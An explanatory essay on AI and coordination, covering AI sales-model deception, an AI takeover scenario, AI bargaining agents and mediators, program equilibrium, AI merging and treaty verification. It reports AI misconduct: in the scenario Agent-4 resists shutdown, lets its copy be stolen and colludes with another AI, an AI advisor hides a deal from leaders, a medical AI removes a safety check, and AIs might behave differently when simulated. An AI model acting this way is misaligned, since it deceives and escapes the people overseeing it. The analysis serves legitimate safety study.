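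The experiment may also illustrate a multipolar trap. A seller that trains its model gains an edge over one that doesn't, but if two rivals train identical models in the same way, neither has an edge and any increase in deception remains. Even in contests between the two training methods, the better one won by less than 2 points on average. El and Zou did not let two rivals keep adapting to each other, so they didn't test whether deception would keep growing.

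Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent, almost the same share as in the simulation. This doesn't show that false claims won them over, and El and Zou ran no such test for elections or social media. Nor did anyone in the experiment receive a disappointing product, return it and warn other buyers. As El and Zou acknowledge, real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize a message that makes things up. A company that lies also risks losing repeat customers, which isn't a risk for a model that makes only one pitch to its audience.

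How well these models obeyed depends on what their owners wanted. A seller who sincerely told the model to be truthful has an alignment problem that better training might solve, but one who cares only about sales got what he wanted, at his customers' expense. An AI provider can refuse to help users who want this. OpenAI's system rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o mini on election content, but they found no comparable restrictions for sales or social media. Anyone can also avoid a provider's restrictions by training an open-weight model, as El and Zou did for their main experiments.

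### Three leading companies instead of one

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, one American company, OpenBrain, dominates the race to build superhuman AI. The group's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind. A Chinese company, DeepCent, trails by about six months.

All three American companies rush their models to market because they need money for more computing power. A hospital network uses NeuroMorph's AI to update its medication software, and the AI removes a safety check, which kills four patients. The public outcry leads to more oversight and safety research. OpenBrain then discovers that its best model, Agent-4, is working against it. The US government orders a shutdown, but Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy and formed an alliance with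 DeepCent's AI. Meanwhile, Elaris has built an aligned model, Elara-3, and the government gives Elaris most of OpenBrain's computing power.

After attacks on a data center and threats of nuclear war, the three AIs strike a deal. Humans keep the Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe, which Elara-3 manages for the United States and its allies. DeepCent's AI gets half, and Agent-4 gets the remaining quarter.

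The scenario's author thinks a larger number of close rivals has three main effects. It puts more pressure on each company to neglect safety, which makes a catastrophe more likely. It brings powerful AI to market sooner, which alerts the public and probably reduces the danger. It also produces a greater variety of AIs, which could help or hurt. To see why, suppose each company independently has a 60 percent chance of building an aligned AI:

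| Companies | Chance that each succeeds | At least one aligned AI | At least one misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 60% | 94% | 78% |
| 3 | 30% | 66% | 97% |

With three companies, the world is more likely to have an aligned AI and also more likely to have a misaligned one. The last row shows what might happen if racing halved each company's chance of success. Real companies use similar methods, so they would tend to succeed or fail together. Adding rivals would then make less difference than it does in the table.

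If both kinds of AI exist, the outcome depends on which becomes more powerful. In the scenario, Elara-3 benefits from telling the truth and from having human support, which gives it more computing power. Agent-4 can break laws, act without permission and threaten attacks that are hard to defend against.

The scenario can't show whether three leading companies would be safer than one, because its author also changed other things. Agent-4 resists being shut down, whereas in the comparable ending of *AI 2027* it does not. Alignment is also slightly easier, and the US government is somewhat more competent. The author gave little weight to the pressure of racing because OpenBrain already spent only 3 percent of its computing power on alignment in *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought events unfolded a bit too fast and too optimistically.

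Elara-3 does what Christiano expects of an aligned AI. It reports the other AIs' offer to the White House and persuades the government to bargain instead of ignoring the threats. The Chinese leaders also rely on an AI for advice, but theirs is misaligned and hides the deal from them, so they sign a treaty without knowing what they will lose by it.

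## How AI could help people reach agreements

Most people in a dispute have no adviser like Elara-3 to bring them offers, and they often fail to make a good deal because arranging it would take too much time or money. The economist Ronald Coase argued that when bargaining is easy, people can settle disputes over harms such as pollution privately, and that this might work better than government intervention.

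CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* illustrates the idea with banana plantations whose pollution harms fishermen. Suppose the last ton of bananas earns the owners $100 and costs the fishermen $250 in lost catch. If the fishermen pay the owners $175 not to grow it, each side is $75 better off. If the fishermen had a legal right to clean water instead, the owners would have to buy permission to pollute. They would offer at most $100, which the fishermen would refuse. The ton would still not be grown, but the fishermen would not have to pay to prevent it.

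The $150 gain from this deal disappears if the transaction costs (the costs of finding partners, bargaining, and checking and enforcing an agreement) exceed it. These costs rise quickly with the number of people. On Alexander's lake, Steve would lose $299 by running his filter for a month, and his neighbors would gain $999, so a deal to keep it on would create $700. But if negotiating took each of the thousand farmers a few minutes worth $1, the talks would cost $1,000. If software could negotiate for a cent per farmer, they would cost $10. Each neighbor would still rather let the others pay Steve, so the farmers would also need something like a contract that takes effect only when everyone has signed.

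### What AI agents could make cheaper

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf, could do most of the work that agreements require. Agents might learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. An agent can ask for dozens of quotes at once. It can also start haggling in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027, because its time isn't scarce in the way a person's is. People might then attempt deals that they would otherwise not have thought worth the trouble.

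Cheap AI agents could also make better market rules practical. Deferred acceptance, a matching method from 1962, has applicants apply to their favorite employers first, and each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants so far. Rejected applicants move down their lists until everyone has either been matched or run out of employers. No applicant and employer then prefer each other to the matches they got. But the method needs full rankings, and nobody can rank thousands of jobs by hand. An agent could work out a ranking from a description of what its client likes.

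How well this works depends on how much the agent has to know about its user's preferences. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, but a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the light and many other things. Small errors about so many preferences can add up to a bad purchase. It also matters whether the agent acts in its user's interest. A shopping site may offer its customers a free agent that steers them toward products the site wants to sell.

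Saving people effort can also create new problems. When AI makes it easy to write tailored job applications, it is sensible for each applicant to send more, but employers then receive so many that they have more trouble finding the right person. Shahidi and colleagues therefore leave open whether AI agents will make people better off overall.

### Facilitation, negotiation, arbitration and matchmaking

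The research group Forethought has worked out what such tools might look like. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* includes four that would help people find and settle deals:

| Tool | What people put in | What they get back |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitation | Their views, in private conversations | A decision or next step that the group can accept |
| Negotiation | Their wishes, told to their own AI delegate | A proposed deal and an account of its trade-offs |
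| Arbitration | A contract, records and evidence | A ruling with reasons, and perhaps an automatic payment |
| Matchmaking | A profile of what they want and can offer | An introduction to a promising partner |

In facilitation, an AI talks briefly with each of 3 to 300 people and maps where they agree and disagree. It looks up background facts and works out who is most likely to know something that would change the group's understanding. Then it proposes a decision, collects complaints and revises the proposal. Forethought considers this the most achievable of the tools. But participants might get their way by lying or by hiding instructions to the AI in their answers.

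In the negotiation tool, each side has an AI delegate that asks its client questions when it is unsure what the client would want. The delegates negotiate through a neutral AI mediator, which can receive secrets without passing them on and looks for deals that all sides would like. Each delegate then reports back to its client. This could go wrong if a delegate has learned to please its client instead of serving the client's interests, and nobody has solved this problem. Forethought also thinks no current system is secure enough for high-stakes negotiations.

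An AI arbitrator would read the contract before any dispute, and the parties would confirm that it had understood the terms. If a dispute arose, it would gather messages and transaction records, interview both sides, simulate a debate between reasonable views of the case and explain its ruling. The loser could pay a small fee for a deeper review, pay a larger one for a human auditor, or go to court. Cheap rulings would make many small deals safer. At present, people may avoid a $200 deal because few would sue over that amount if a lawyer cost $2,000. But AI systems can't yet weigh conflicting digital evidence about events in the physical world, and their rulings matter only if courts recognize them or the contract can enforce itself.

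An AI matchmaker distills a person's posts, searches and chat history into a private profile and compares it with other people's. It reveals only enough to show whether two people should talk. Making the profiles more visible makes it easier for companies and governments to use them for surveillance, but complete secrecy would help criminals find partners. The matchmaker is also of little use until many people have joined.

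Different AI tools suit different games. Skyrms's stag hunters did better when they could find one another, and a matchmaker would help people do that. A facilitator that shows everyone the same summary could bring a group close to common knowledge. Neither tool would be enough in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the players need a penalty for defecting. Arbitration could supply that penalty, but only if the loser is forced to accept it.

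### A price for every nuisance

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, has a more ambitious vision. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, he imagines that everyone has a personal agent that knows their preferences in detail. If you have a child with asthma, your agent quotes diesel trucks a fee for using your street. Each truck's agent either pays or chooses another route. If a neighbor in labor has to get to the hospital, everyone's agents lower their prices to clear the road. Krier thinks such bargains could replace many blunt rules, because no planner can know how much each person minds noise, fumes or a detour.

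Krier's harder case is a developer who wants to put up an ugly building in a residential neighborhood. In his scheme, the developer has to find a price that every homeowner will accept, so one owner could block the deal by demanding a fortune. He proposes a bargaining club in which each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, the software turns these into a single offer, and everyone gets the same amount. He says owners would then do best to answer honestly, since exaggerating might prevent a deal and wouldn't raise their own payment.

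That is true of most owners but not of the most reluctant one. Suppose nine owners would accept $10,000 and the tenth wants $20,000. All ten would accept $20,000 each, or $200,000 in total. If the tenth owner claims to need $30,000, the total rises to $300,000, and a developer willing to spend $400,000 will still pay it. The tenth owner gains an extra $10,000 by exaggerating. Krier also suggests making people who set very high prices pay a regular tax on the value they claim. This could work, but it requires somebody with the power to tax them.

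Krier would keep a state to enforce contracts, protect basic rights, and prohibit things that nobody should be able to buy. He writes that someone who wants to release a deadly germ "is not a market participant to be bargained with".

AI developers fall in between. They don't want a disaster, and a deal could change what they do. But as with the bananas, the outcome for each side depends on who starts with which rights. The public has to pay developers to slow down if they have the right to build dangerous systems, but developers have to buy the public's consent if people have a right not to be endangered. Krier thinks these initial rights are a matter for democratic politics, which his agents could inform but not replace.

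### When one side has the better agent

Bargaining can be voluntary and still favor the rich. Krier gives the example of a poor farmer who sells a factory the right to pollute for very little because he needs the cash immediately. Better agents would not change that, and they might widen the gap between rich and poor. One reader objected on the website of the Cosmos Institute, which published Krier's essay, that in a world with contracts for everything, the rich would have better agents and so would do better.

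Krier expects agents to become so cheap that unequal access to them hardly matters, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But a better phone doesn't give one caller an advantage over the other, whereas a better agent may win a negotiation against one that is good enough by itself. Until agents become that cheap, governments could give people vouchers for an agent or a basic allowance of computing power, much as they provide public defenders.

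An experiment among Anthropic's staff suggests that AI could help people reach agreements. For *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell or buy. Each employee got a $100 budget, and Claude agents then traded for them for a week without asking anyone for approval. In the market whose results counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

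Anthropic ran three more markets alongside this one, and didn't tell the participants until the end which one was real or how they differed. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or by the much smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences were substantial, since the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

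People with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what they got with Haiku. If customers can't tell that their agent is getting them worse deals, competition between providers will do little to correct the problem.

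The experiment shows that agents can close small deals, though one agent bought its client a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It doesn't show how many deals people would have missed without agents, because no group traded without them for comparison. All the participants were also volunteers from one office.

### What AI mediators have achieved so far

Early experiments tested whether AI could help people talk about politics. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express and advocate their views. Neither changed their position on the policy they discussed.

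The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought rational people could reach agreement by deliberating under ideal conditions. It is designed to write a statement that a divided group will endorse. Each member first writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to simulate a ranked-choice election and shows the group the winners. Members vote, criticize the favorite, and then vote on revised versions.

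*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI mediator with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One member of each group acted as the human mediator, after some training, and was promised a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. The other members chose the AI's statement over the human's 56 percent of the time. In later groups, members preferred the AI's revised statement to its first one 64 to 68 percent of the time. Their views also moved closer together, which did not happen when people only exchanged opinions.

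Beating amateurs by 56 to 44 is a modest success, though the system used Chinchilla, a language model that is now very old. The more serious limit is that participants gave up nothing by endorsing a statement. All thousand fish farmers could endorse a statement that the lake should be clean and keep polluting it.

A machine could have a clear advantage in large groups, since no human mediator can absorb a thousand opinions. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine these ten at a time, and then combine the ten results into one. Residents could inspect every stage. But the experiments used groups of about five. In a large group, the machine might produce bland statements that nobody objects to, or include opinions that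 nobody expressed.

*Habermolt* (2026) points out that a faster mediator doesn't save participants effort, because they still have to read, write and come back. It explores AI representatives that deliberate for them. A more basic objection is that agreement may be the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) relays Volpe's argument that a machine built to maximize consensus may conflict with real deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not think people should deliberate to reach consensus.

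Disputes over money are a harder test, because each side has to give something up. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had 164 people play an online seller quarreling with a customer over a basketball jersey. The customer, played by the AI model GPT-4o, claimed to have received the wrong jersey and wanted a refund. The seller thought the customer had misread the listing, and each had posted a bad review of the other. Some pairs had GPT-5 as their mediator, some had an untrained person recruited online, and some had nobody:

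| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
| Untrained person | 50 | 58% |

Differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53), so the experiment doesn't show that AI mediation produced more agreements. AI mediation did seem to calm people down. Sellers' messages expressed less anger, fear and sadness after the AI stepped in than before, while human mediators had no significant effect. Another AI model scored these emotions, and its scores for anger agreed only moderately with people's.

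The AI also suggested a trade-off in 38 percent of its chances to speak, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators. It might propose that the buyer return the jersey for a full refund and pay the shipping, and that both then revise their reviews. Such trades help most when the two sides care about different things. In those disputes, sellers scored higher with an AI mediator than with a human one. The two sides' combined score was also higher, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

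A smaller study, *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), compared AI and human mediators at preparing people for mediation. Twenty people prepared with an AI and 18 with a human. Trust in the mediator and confidence in the outcome rose by similar amounts in both groups, but neither group became significantly more willing to see the other side's point of view. These results are participants' own ratings from right after the preparation, so they are weak evidence of whether an agreement would follow.

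### What both sides have reason to hide

The mediators in the jersey experiment could see how many points out of 100 each side had assigned to the refund, the reviews and an apology. This was an unusual advantage, because in most negotiations each side keeps that information to itself, with good reason.

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $800 for a painting and its owner would accept anything above $400. If both told a mediator the truth, and the mediator split the difference, the price would be $600. The buyer could lower the price to $500 by claiming a limit of $600. But if the owner's true minimum were $700, the same lie would prevent a deal worth $100 to them combined.

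In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can ensure that every mutually beneficial deal goes through. Their theorem applies when only each side knows what the item being traded is worth to it, the two sides' ranges of possible values overlap, taking part is voluntary and no outsider puts in money.

In the standard example, the buyer's and owner's values are each equally likely to fall anywhere from $0 to $1,000. If the mediator splits the difference and both sides shade their claims as well as they can, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer offers two thirds of the buyer's true value plus $83, and the owner asks two thirds of the owner's true value plus $250. A buyer whose true value is $800 then offers about $617, and an owner whose true value is $600 asks $650. They make no deal, although any price between $600 and $800 would have suited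 both.

With these strategies, they trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the owner's by at least a quarter of the range, or $250. To see how much is lost, let d be the amount by which the buyer's value exceeds the owner's. A positive gap of size d occurs with density 1 − d, so the average gain if every good deal went through would be

∫₀¹ d(1 − d) dd = 1/6.

Starting the integral at 1/4 instead of 0 gives 9/64, about 84 percent of 1/6. No other procedure does better in this example. About 44 percent of the good deals fail, but they are the ones with the smallest gains.

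Even a mediator that works instantly and for free faces the same limit, because people still have reason to hide information from it. Forethought acknowledges that misleading a mediator will sometimes be advantageous, and hopes for designs in which it rarely helps, helps only a little, or helps at times that are hard to predict. A loyal AI delegate could make the problem worse by slanting its client's claims more skillfully than the client would.

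There are ways to lose fewer worthwhile deals. An outsider can subsidize the deal. If everyone knows that the buyer values the item at more than $600 and the owner values it at less, they can always trade at a fixed price of $600. In a market with many buyers and sellers, nobody can move the price much by exaggerating. A mediator might also check each side's claims against private records, if both sides trusted the mediator with them.

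Competition would do little to help two governments agree on a pause in AI development, since neither can switch to another negotiating partner. Each has a reason to exaggerate what it would give up by pausing, to win better terms. They will probably still agree if both consider a pause much better than a race, but bluffing could prevent an agreement if they consider it only slightly better. The two governments would then lose little, but everyone else endangered by the race could lose enormously.

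### Whether the tools would arrive in time

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, argues in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* that people should try to have such tools working before AGI arrives. It points out that useful inventions often go unused. Researchers had shown by the mid-2000s that the technology behind mRNA vaccines worked, but the COVID-19 vaccines arrived only in late 2020. Getting good verification tools even a few months earlier might let companies or countries agree on safety commitments before they build dangerous systems. People can also start building these tools without the consent of officials or companies, which slowing AI down would require.

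Companies will probably build the profitable tools anyway, which is one objection to working on them. But Forethought expects diplomats to adopt the tools later than businesses do, and thinks agreements among whole societies may lag too. Work on the tools could also speed up dangerous AI, though 80,000 Hours considers the effect tiny compared with that of the billions already going into AGI. It recommends that only a few hundred more people join the field at this stage, because nobody yet knows which projects will help.

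If Amodei was right in September 2026 to expect grave danger within 6 to 12 months, a tool meant to help with an agreement on pacing would have to win the trust of companies and governments within that time.

The internet is a reason for caution. It too made offers much easier to find and compare, and Shahidi and colleagues recall that many economists predicted price differences for the same goods would disappear. Those differences mostly persisted. Sellers learned to make prices harder to compare, and better search helped customers find the particular product they liked, which let its seller charge more for it. AI agents could have the same effects. The comparison has limits, because the internet mostly helped people find and contact one another, while AI can also draft terms, look for trade-offs and judge disputes. But it shows that we can't assume the other side of a deal will behave as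 before when bargaining gets easier.

Rivals must also both consent to an AI mediator or arbitrator before it can help them reach an agreement, whereas either side can use an AI delegate on its own. OpenAI would be unlikely to let Claude settle its terms with Anthropic, and China has little reason to trust an American model that might favor its makers or leak what it is told. Even if several neutral mediators existed, each side would prefer the one most likely to favor it, as in the Battle of the Sexes game.

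People usually find it easier to choose an arbitrator before a dispute, when neither side knows who will need a favorable ruling. Both Krier and Forethought would start with matters as small as the office thermostat. Forethought also suggests giving an AI arbitrator the evidence from real cases that human arbitrators still decide, so that people can compare the results. AI companies could try this on an ordinary contract dispute long before they needed help negotiating a pause.

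## How AI could make promises checkable and binding

People can agree to cooperate and still cheat. If two players in Skyrms's prisoner's dilemma promise to cooperate, each can still raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by breaking the promise, and the other may find out too late to respond. To rely on a promise, people need either a way to check that the other side is keeping it or a commitment device, which is anything that makes breaking the promise impossible or unprofitable.

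The less likely cheaters are to be caught, the larger the fine needed to deter them. A fine of $300 a month would keep Steve from switching off his filter if he were certain to be caught, but if inspectors catch only one cheater in ten, the fine has to be above $2,990. AI could make checking cheaper and more thorough. AI systems might also be able to commit themselves in a way people can't, because one program can read another before either acts.

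### A program that cooperates only with its copy

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, analyzed a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a computer program that chooses for the player. Each program can read the other's source code before it decides. A program equilibrium is a set of programs from which no player could gain by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz's main example, which other researchers had already found in the 1980s, fits on one line:

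*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If both players submit this program, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 2. Neither player can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the players meet only once.

The same method can support very uneven bargains. Suppose both players submit the same program, which always cooperates for the first player and cooperates 60 percent of the time for the second, but defects if the other player's program is different. The first player gets 2.2 on average and the second gets 3.4. Both do better than the 2 they would get from mutual defection, so neither gains by switching programs, and this is an equilibrium too. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any achievable payoffs that give each player at least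 as much as it could secure if the others tried to punish it. Programs can therefore enforce a deal, but the players still have to agree on which one.

The copy-checking program is also fragile. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies such games, told Filan (2026) in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP that an extra space would break it. So would wording the same rule differently, such as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate", because the two programs' texts would no longer match and they would defect against each other. Rival companies would have to agree on every character, and cooperation would end if one of them later fixed a typo.

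### Copying what the other program would do

An obvious repair is a program that runs the other program, sees what it does and does the same. But if both players submit one, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this by adding a small probability, ε, of cooperating outright:

*With probability ε, cooperate. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and do what it does.*

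Suppose ε is 10 percent and programs A and B both follow this rule. Nine times in ten, A simulates B. The simulated B will usually simulate A, which may simulate B again, and so on. Each program in the chain has a 10 percent chance of cooperating outright, so the chain ends after nine simulations on average, and fewer than 1 in 100 chains reach fifty. The last program cooperates, and each earlier program copies the one it simulated, back to the real A. The real B reaches the same result through its own chain, so the two always cooperate.

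A player who submits a program that always defects gets 4 when the other program cooperates outright and 2 the rest of the time. That averages 4ε + 2(1 − ε), or 2 + 2ε, which is 2.2 when ε is 10 percent. A player therefore gains nothing by defecting as long as ε is no more than one half. This is the same condition that makes cooperation possible in a repeated game, with simulations in place of future rounds and 1 − ε in place of δ, the weight on the future. Oesterheld compares the program to Tit for Tat, since both begin by cooperating and then copy their opponent.

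| Other program | What the copy-checker does | What Oesterheld's program does |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| The same rule with an extra space | Defects | Cooperates |
| Always cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| Always defects | Defects | Defects, except with probability ε |

Programs can also cooperate by proving things about each other. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots will cooperate, even though each first needs a proof about the other. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, if you can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then you can prove the statement itself. The statement "both FairBots cooperate" meets this condition, because if it had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate,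 making the statement true. A proof therefore exists, so both FairBots find it and cooperate.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) showed that Oesterheld's program also cooperates with FairBot, so the designers can choose different approaches, although the copy-checker cooperates with neither program.

Simulation is harder to use in larger groups. If each program has to simulate two others and ε is 10 percent, every run starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the simulations can multiply forever. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) prevent this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many layers to simulate. They also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation can't support every bargain that copy-checking can.

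### Whether AI systems could read each other

Language models can already read simple programs fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time with comments and revealing class names removed, and 84 percent of the time with all names scrambled. Newer models would probably read code better, but they would also be better at writing misleading code. In the same study, models told to deceive where it helped wrote some programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead the other player.

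*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) uses strategies written in plain language instead of code. Nine strategies took turns deciding whether to split a sum equally with another strategy or keep it all. A language model read both strategies and carried out the decider's instructions. Strategies that split with cooperators but not with exploiters did best. Glass argues that this setup is closer to real life, where people learn about an organization by investigating it, not by reading its source code. But the model followed each strategy as written, whereas a real company can publish a generous policy and ignore it.

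The bigger problem is that modern AI systems are neural networks, whose behavior depends on billions of numbers set during training. The code that runs them reveals almost nothing about what they will do. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* compares AIs reading each other's source code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans.

Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to prove much about a large neural network. Simulation only requires running the other system, which they see as an advantage. But a company would have to give its rival a working copy of its model, which is probably its most valuable secret. The theory also assumes that a program can't tell whether it is in a simulation. An AI that could tell might cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real interaction.

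Even reading the code perfectly would not help if the other side ran different code. A developer could show its rivals a harmless model and use another one.

### Merging two AIs into one

Two AIs might avoid some of these problems by merging into a single system. In *trade or merge?*, the cryptographer Wei Dai (2008) compared AIs to companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these difficulties, but the owners then have to make sure that a larger staff works in their interest. Dai thought AIs might find merging much more attractive than companies do, because two AIs could build a new AI to pursue a combination of their goals and transfer everything they controlled to it.

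Suppose two AIs, A and B, agree that A would have a 90 percent chance of winning a war between them, and that the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die that gives A control nine times in ten. But if A lost the roll, it could attack anyway, which would cut B's overall chance of keeping control from 10 percent to 1 percent, so B has good reason to refuse. If they merged into one AI that gave some weight to B's goals, no separate A would remain to break the deal.

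Robin Hanson had hoped that powerful machines would respect people's property because they would need the same laws to keep the peace among themselves. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replies that machines that can merge would not need those laws. Dai also warns that an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down may be unable to merge with one that doesn't. If merging is a big advantage, the safer AI would be less competitive.

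The argument assumes that an AI can identify its goals and combine them with another AI's. A neural network may have no separate part that contains its goals, and current AIs can't merge their goals like this. Dai thinks competition would favor AIs whose goals are easy to isolate, because they could cooperate better. That might happen, but nobody knows whether such AIs would be as capable in other ways. The AIs would also have to bargain over how much weight to give each one's goals, and each might exaggerate its strength to get more weight.

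A could also lie about its goals. This might matter less if both AIs watch the new one being built and transfer their resources to it gradually. But they would have to understand the new AI well enough to notice if it secretly favored one of them.

### A sealed room for secrets

People can let a machine act for them, even though they can't submit their own source code. Suppose the players in a prisoner's dilemma can delegate their decisions to a mediator that follows a published rule. If both delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects for that player. Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it earns 3 instead of 2 when the other player also delegates. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that current language models consistently defected in one-shot dilemmas. Mediators and contracts with payments between the players were the most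 effective of the four remedies it tested.

A mediator can do more if both sides tell it their secrets, but they may fear a leak. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller et al., 2025) describes how John Harrison, an 18th-century clockmaker, revealed a clock that let sailors work out their longitude, couldn't take the idea back, and struggled for decades to get his reward. Many inventors today face the same choice between showing an investor too much and showing too little to get funding.

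Stephenson and colleagues propose using a trusted execution environment, secure hardware that keeps data hidden even from the computer's owner. An inventor and an investor each send an AI agent into it. The inventor's agent reveals the invention, and the two agents bargain. If they agree, the system releases the invention and the payment together; otherwise, it deletes everything. Suppose an invention is worth $1 million with the investor's help and $400,000 without it. If the agents split the $600,000 gain equally, the inventor gets $700,000.

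AI companies could use the same setup to discuss a pause. Each would tell an AI mediator the longest pause it could accept and what it would need in return, and the mediator would report only whether a deal was possible. If the talks failed, nobody would learn who had refused or why. But a company could still work out a rival's limit by repeatedly changing its own offer. If the limit was a whole number of months from 1 to 16, four yes-or-no answers would be enough to find it. The mediator would have to restrict how often each side could try.

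The same hardware could also show which program a machine is running. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes remote attestation, in which outsiders use cryptography to check that specific code is running on genuine secure hardware. They can also check a model's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model. This would prevent a developer from showing outsiders one model and running another on that machine. But a hash can't show whether the model is honest or competent.

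Both sides would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, the AI's judgment and the instructions it received. The AI agents may also be unable to tell whether the room is secure. In *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), the agent representing an inventor gets its information about the hardware's guarantees from text in its instructions, and such text could be false.

Real secure hardware also has flaws. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting a secret among several providers, so that thieves would need help from k of them. If each break-in has a chance p of leaving evidence and each provider pays a penalty C if anyone notices, theft doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

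kC(1 − (1 − p)^k)/(1 − p)^k.

With a penalty of $10 million and a 50 percent chance of detection, one provider can protect a secret worth up to $10 million, and three can protect one worth up to $210 million, because the three would escape detection only one time in eight and would have to share the proceeds. But a leading AI company's secrets could be worth far more than that. If all the providers used chips with the same flaw, their break-ins might also go undetected together. And a government that wanted a rival's model might not care about a fine.

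### Checking for a breach

Forethought proposes using a confidential AI auditor to check whether two parties are keeping an agreement. The parties first agree on the questions it will answer, such as whether a company has trained a model above a certain size. The auditor examines all the company's records and asks for anything that seems to be missing. It then tells both parties its answers, how complete its access was, and whether anyone tried to mislead it, and deletes the data.

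A mistaken accusation could destroy the agreement the auditor is supposed to protect. An auditor with a 1 percent chance each month of reporting a breach that didn't happen has about a 21 percent chance of making at least one false accusation within two years. Human inspectors could investigate before anyone retaliated, but they would need to see some of the secrets the auditor was meant to keep hidden.

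An auditor also can't find a project that leaves no trace in the records it receives. For AI development, inspectors could look for the chips. Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10^25 operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Ten thousand chips would reach the limit in 29 days, but 100 chips would need almost eight years. Ten thousand chips also use as much electricity as thousands of homes, which makes them hard to hide. No single method would be enough, since each has its own weakness:

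| Method | What it could reveal | How a cheater might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records and chip counts | Who owns enough chips | Smuggling chips |
| Satellite images and power use | Large data centers | Using many small sites |
| Reports from secure chips | Which programs are running | Tampering with the chips |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether a company trained the model it declared | Training another model elsewhere |
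| Visits and interviews | Undeclared projects | Refusing access or lying |

Inspectors could check a sample of a company's training record instead of repeating the whole training run. If the company had falsified 1 percent of the record, checking 300 randomly chosen pieces would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false piece. They would have to catch a cheater early enough to stop it from gaining a decisive lead.

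Better training methods would gradually weaken any limit based on computing power. If a developer could train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, 1,000 hidden chips could do in a month what once took 10,000. Inspectors would then have to find much smaller sites, or governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

By December 2026, the human methods were closer to use than the automated ones. Anthropic's outside evaluators, and the auditors that six American companies had promised to hire, could reveal a good deal about those companies, but they don't let China and the United States check each other's companies. Secure hardware can already process private questions to an AI model. Using it to protect a treaty is much harder, because a government that wants to cheat may own the building where the chips are kept and have years to take them apart.

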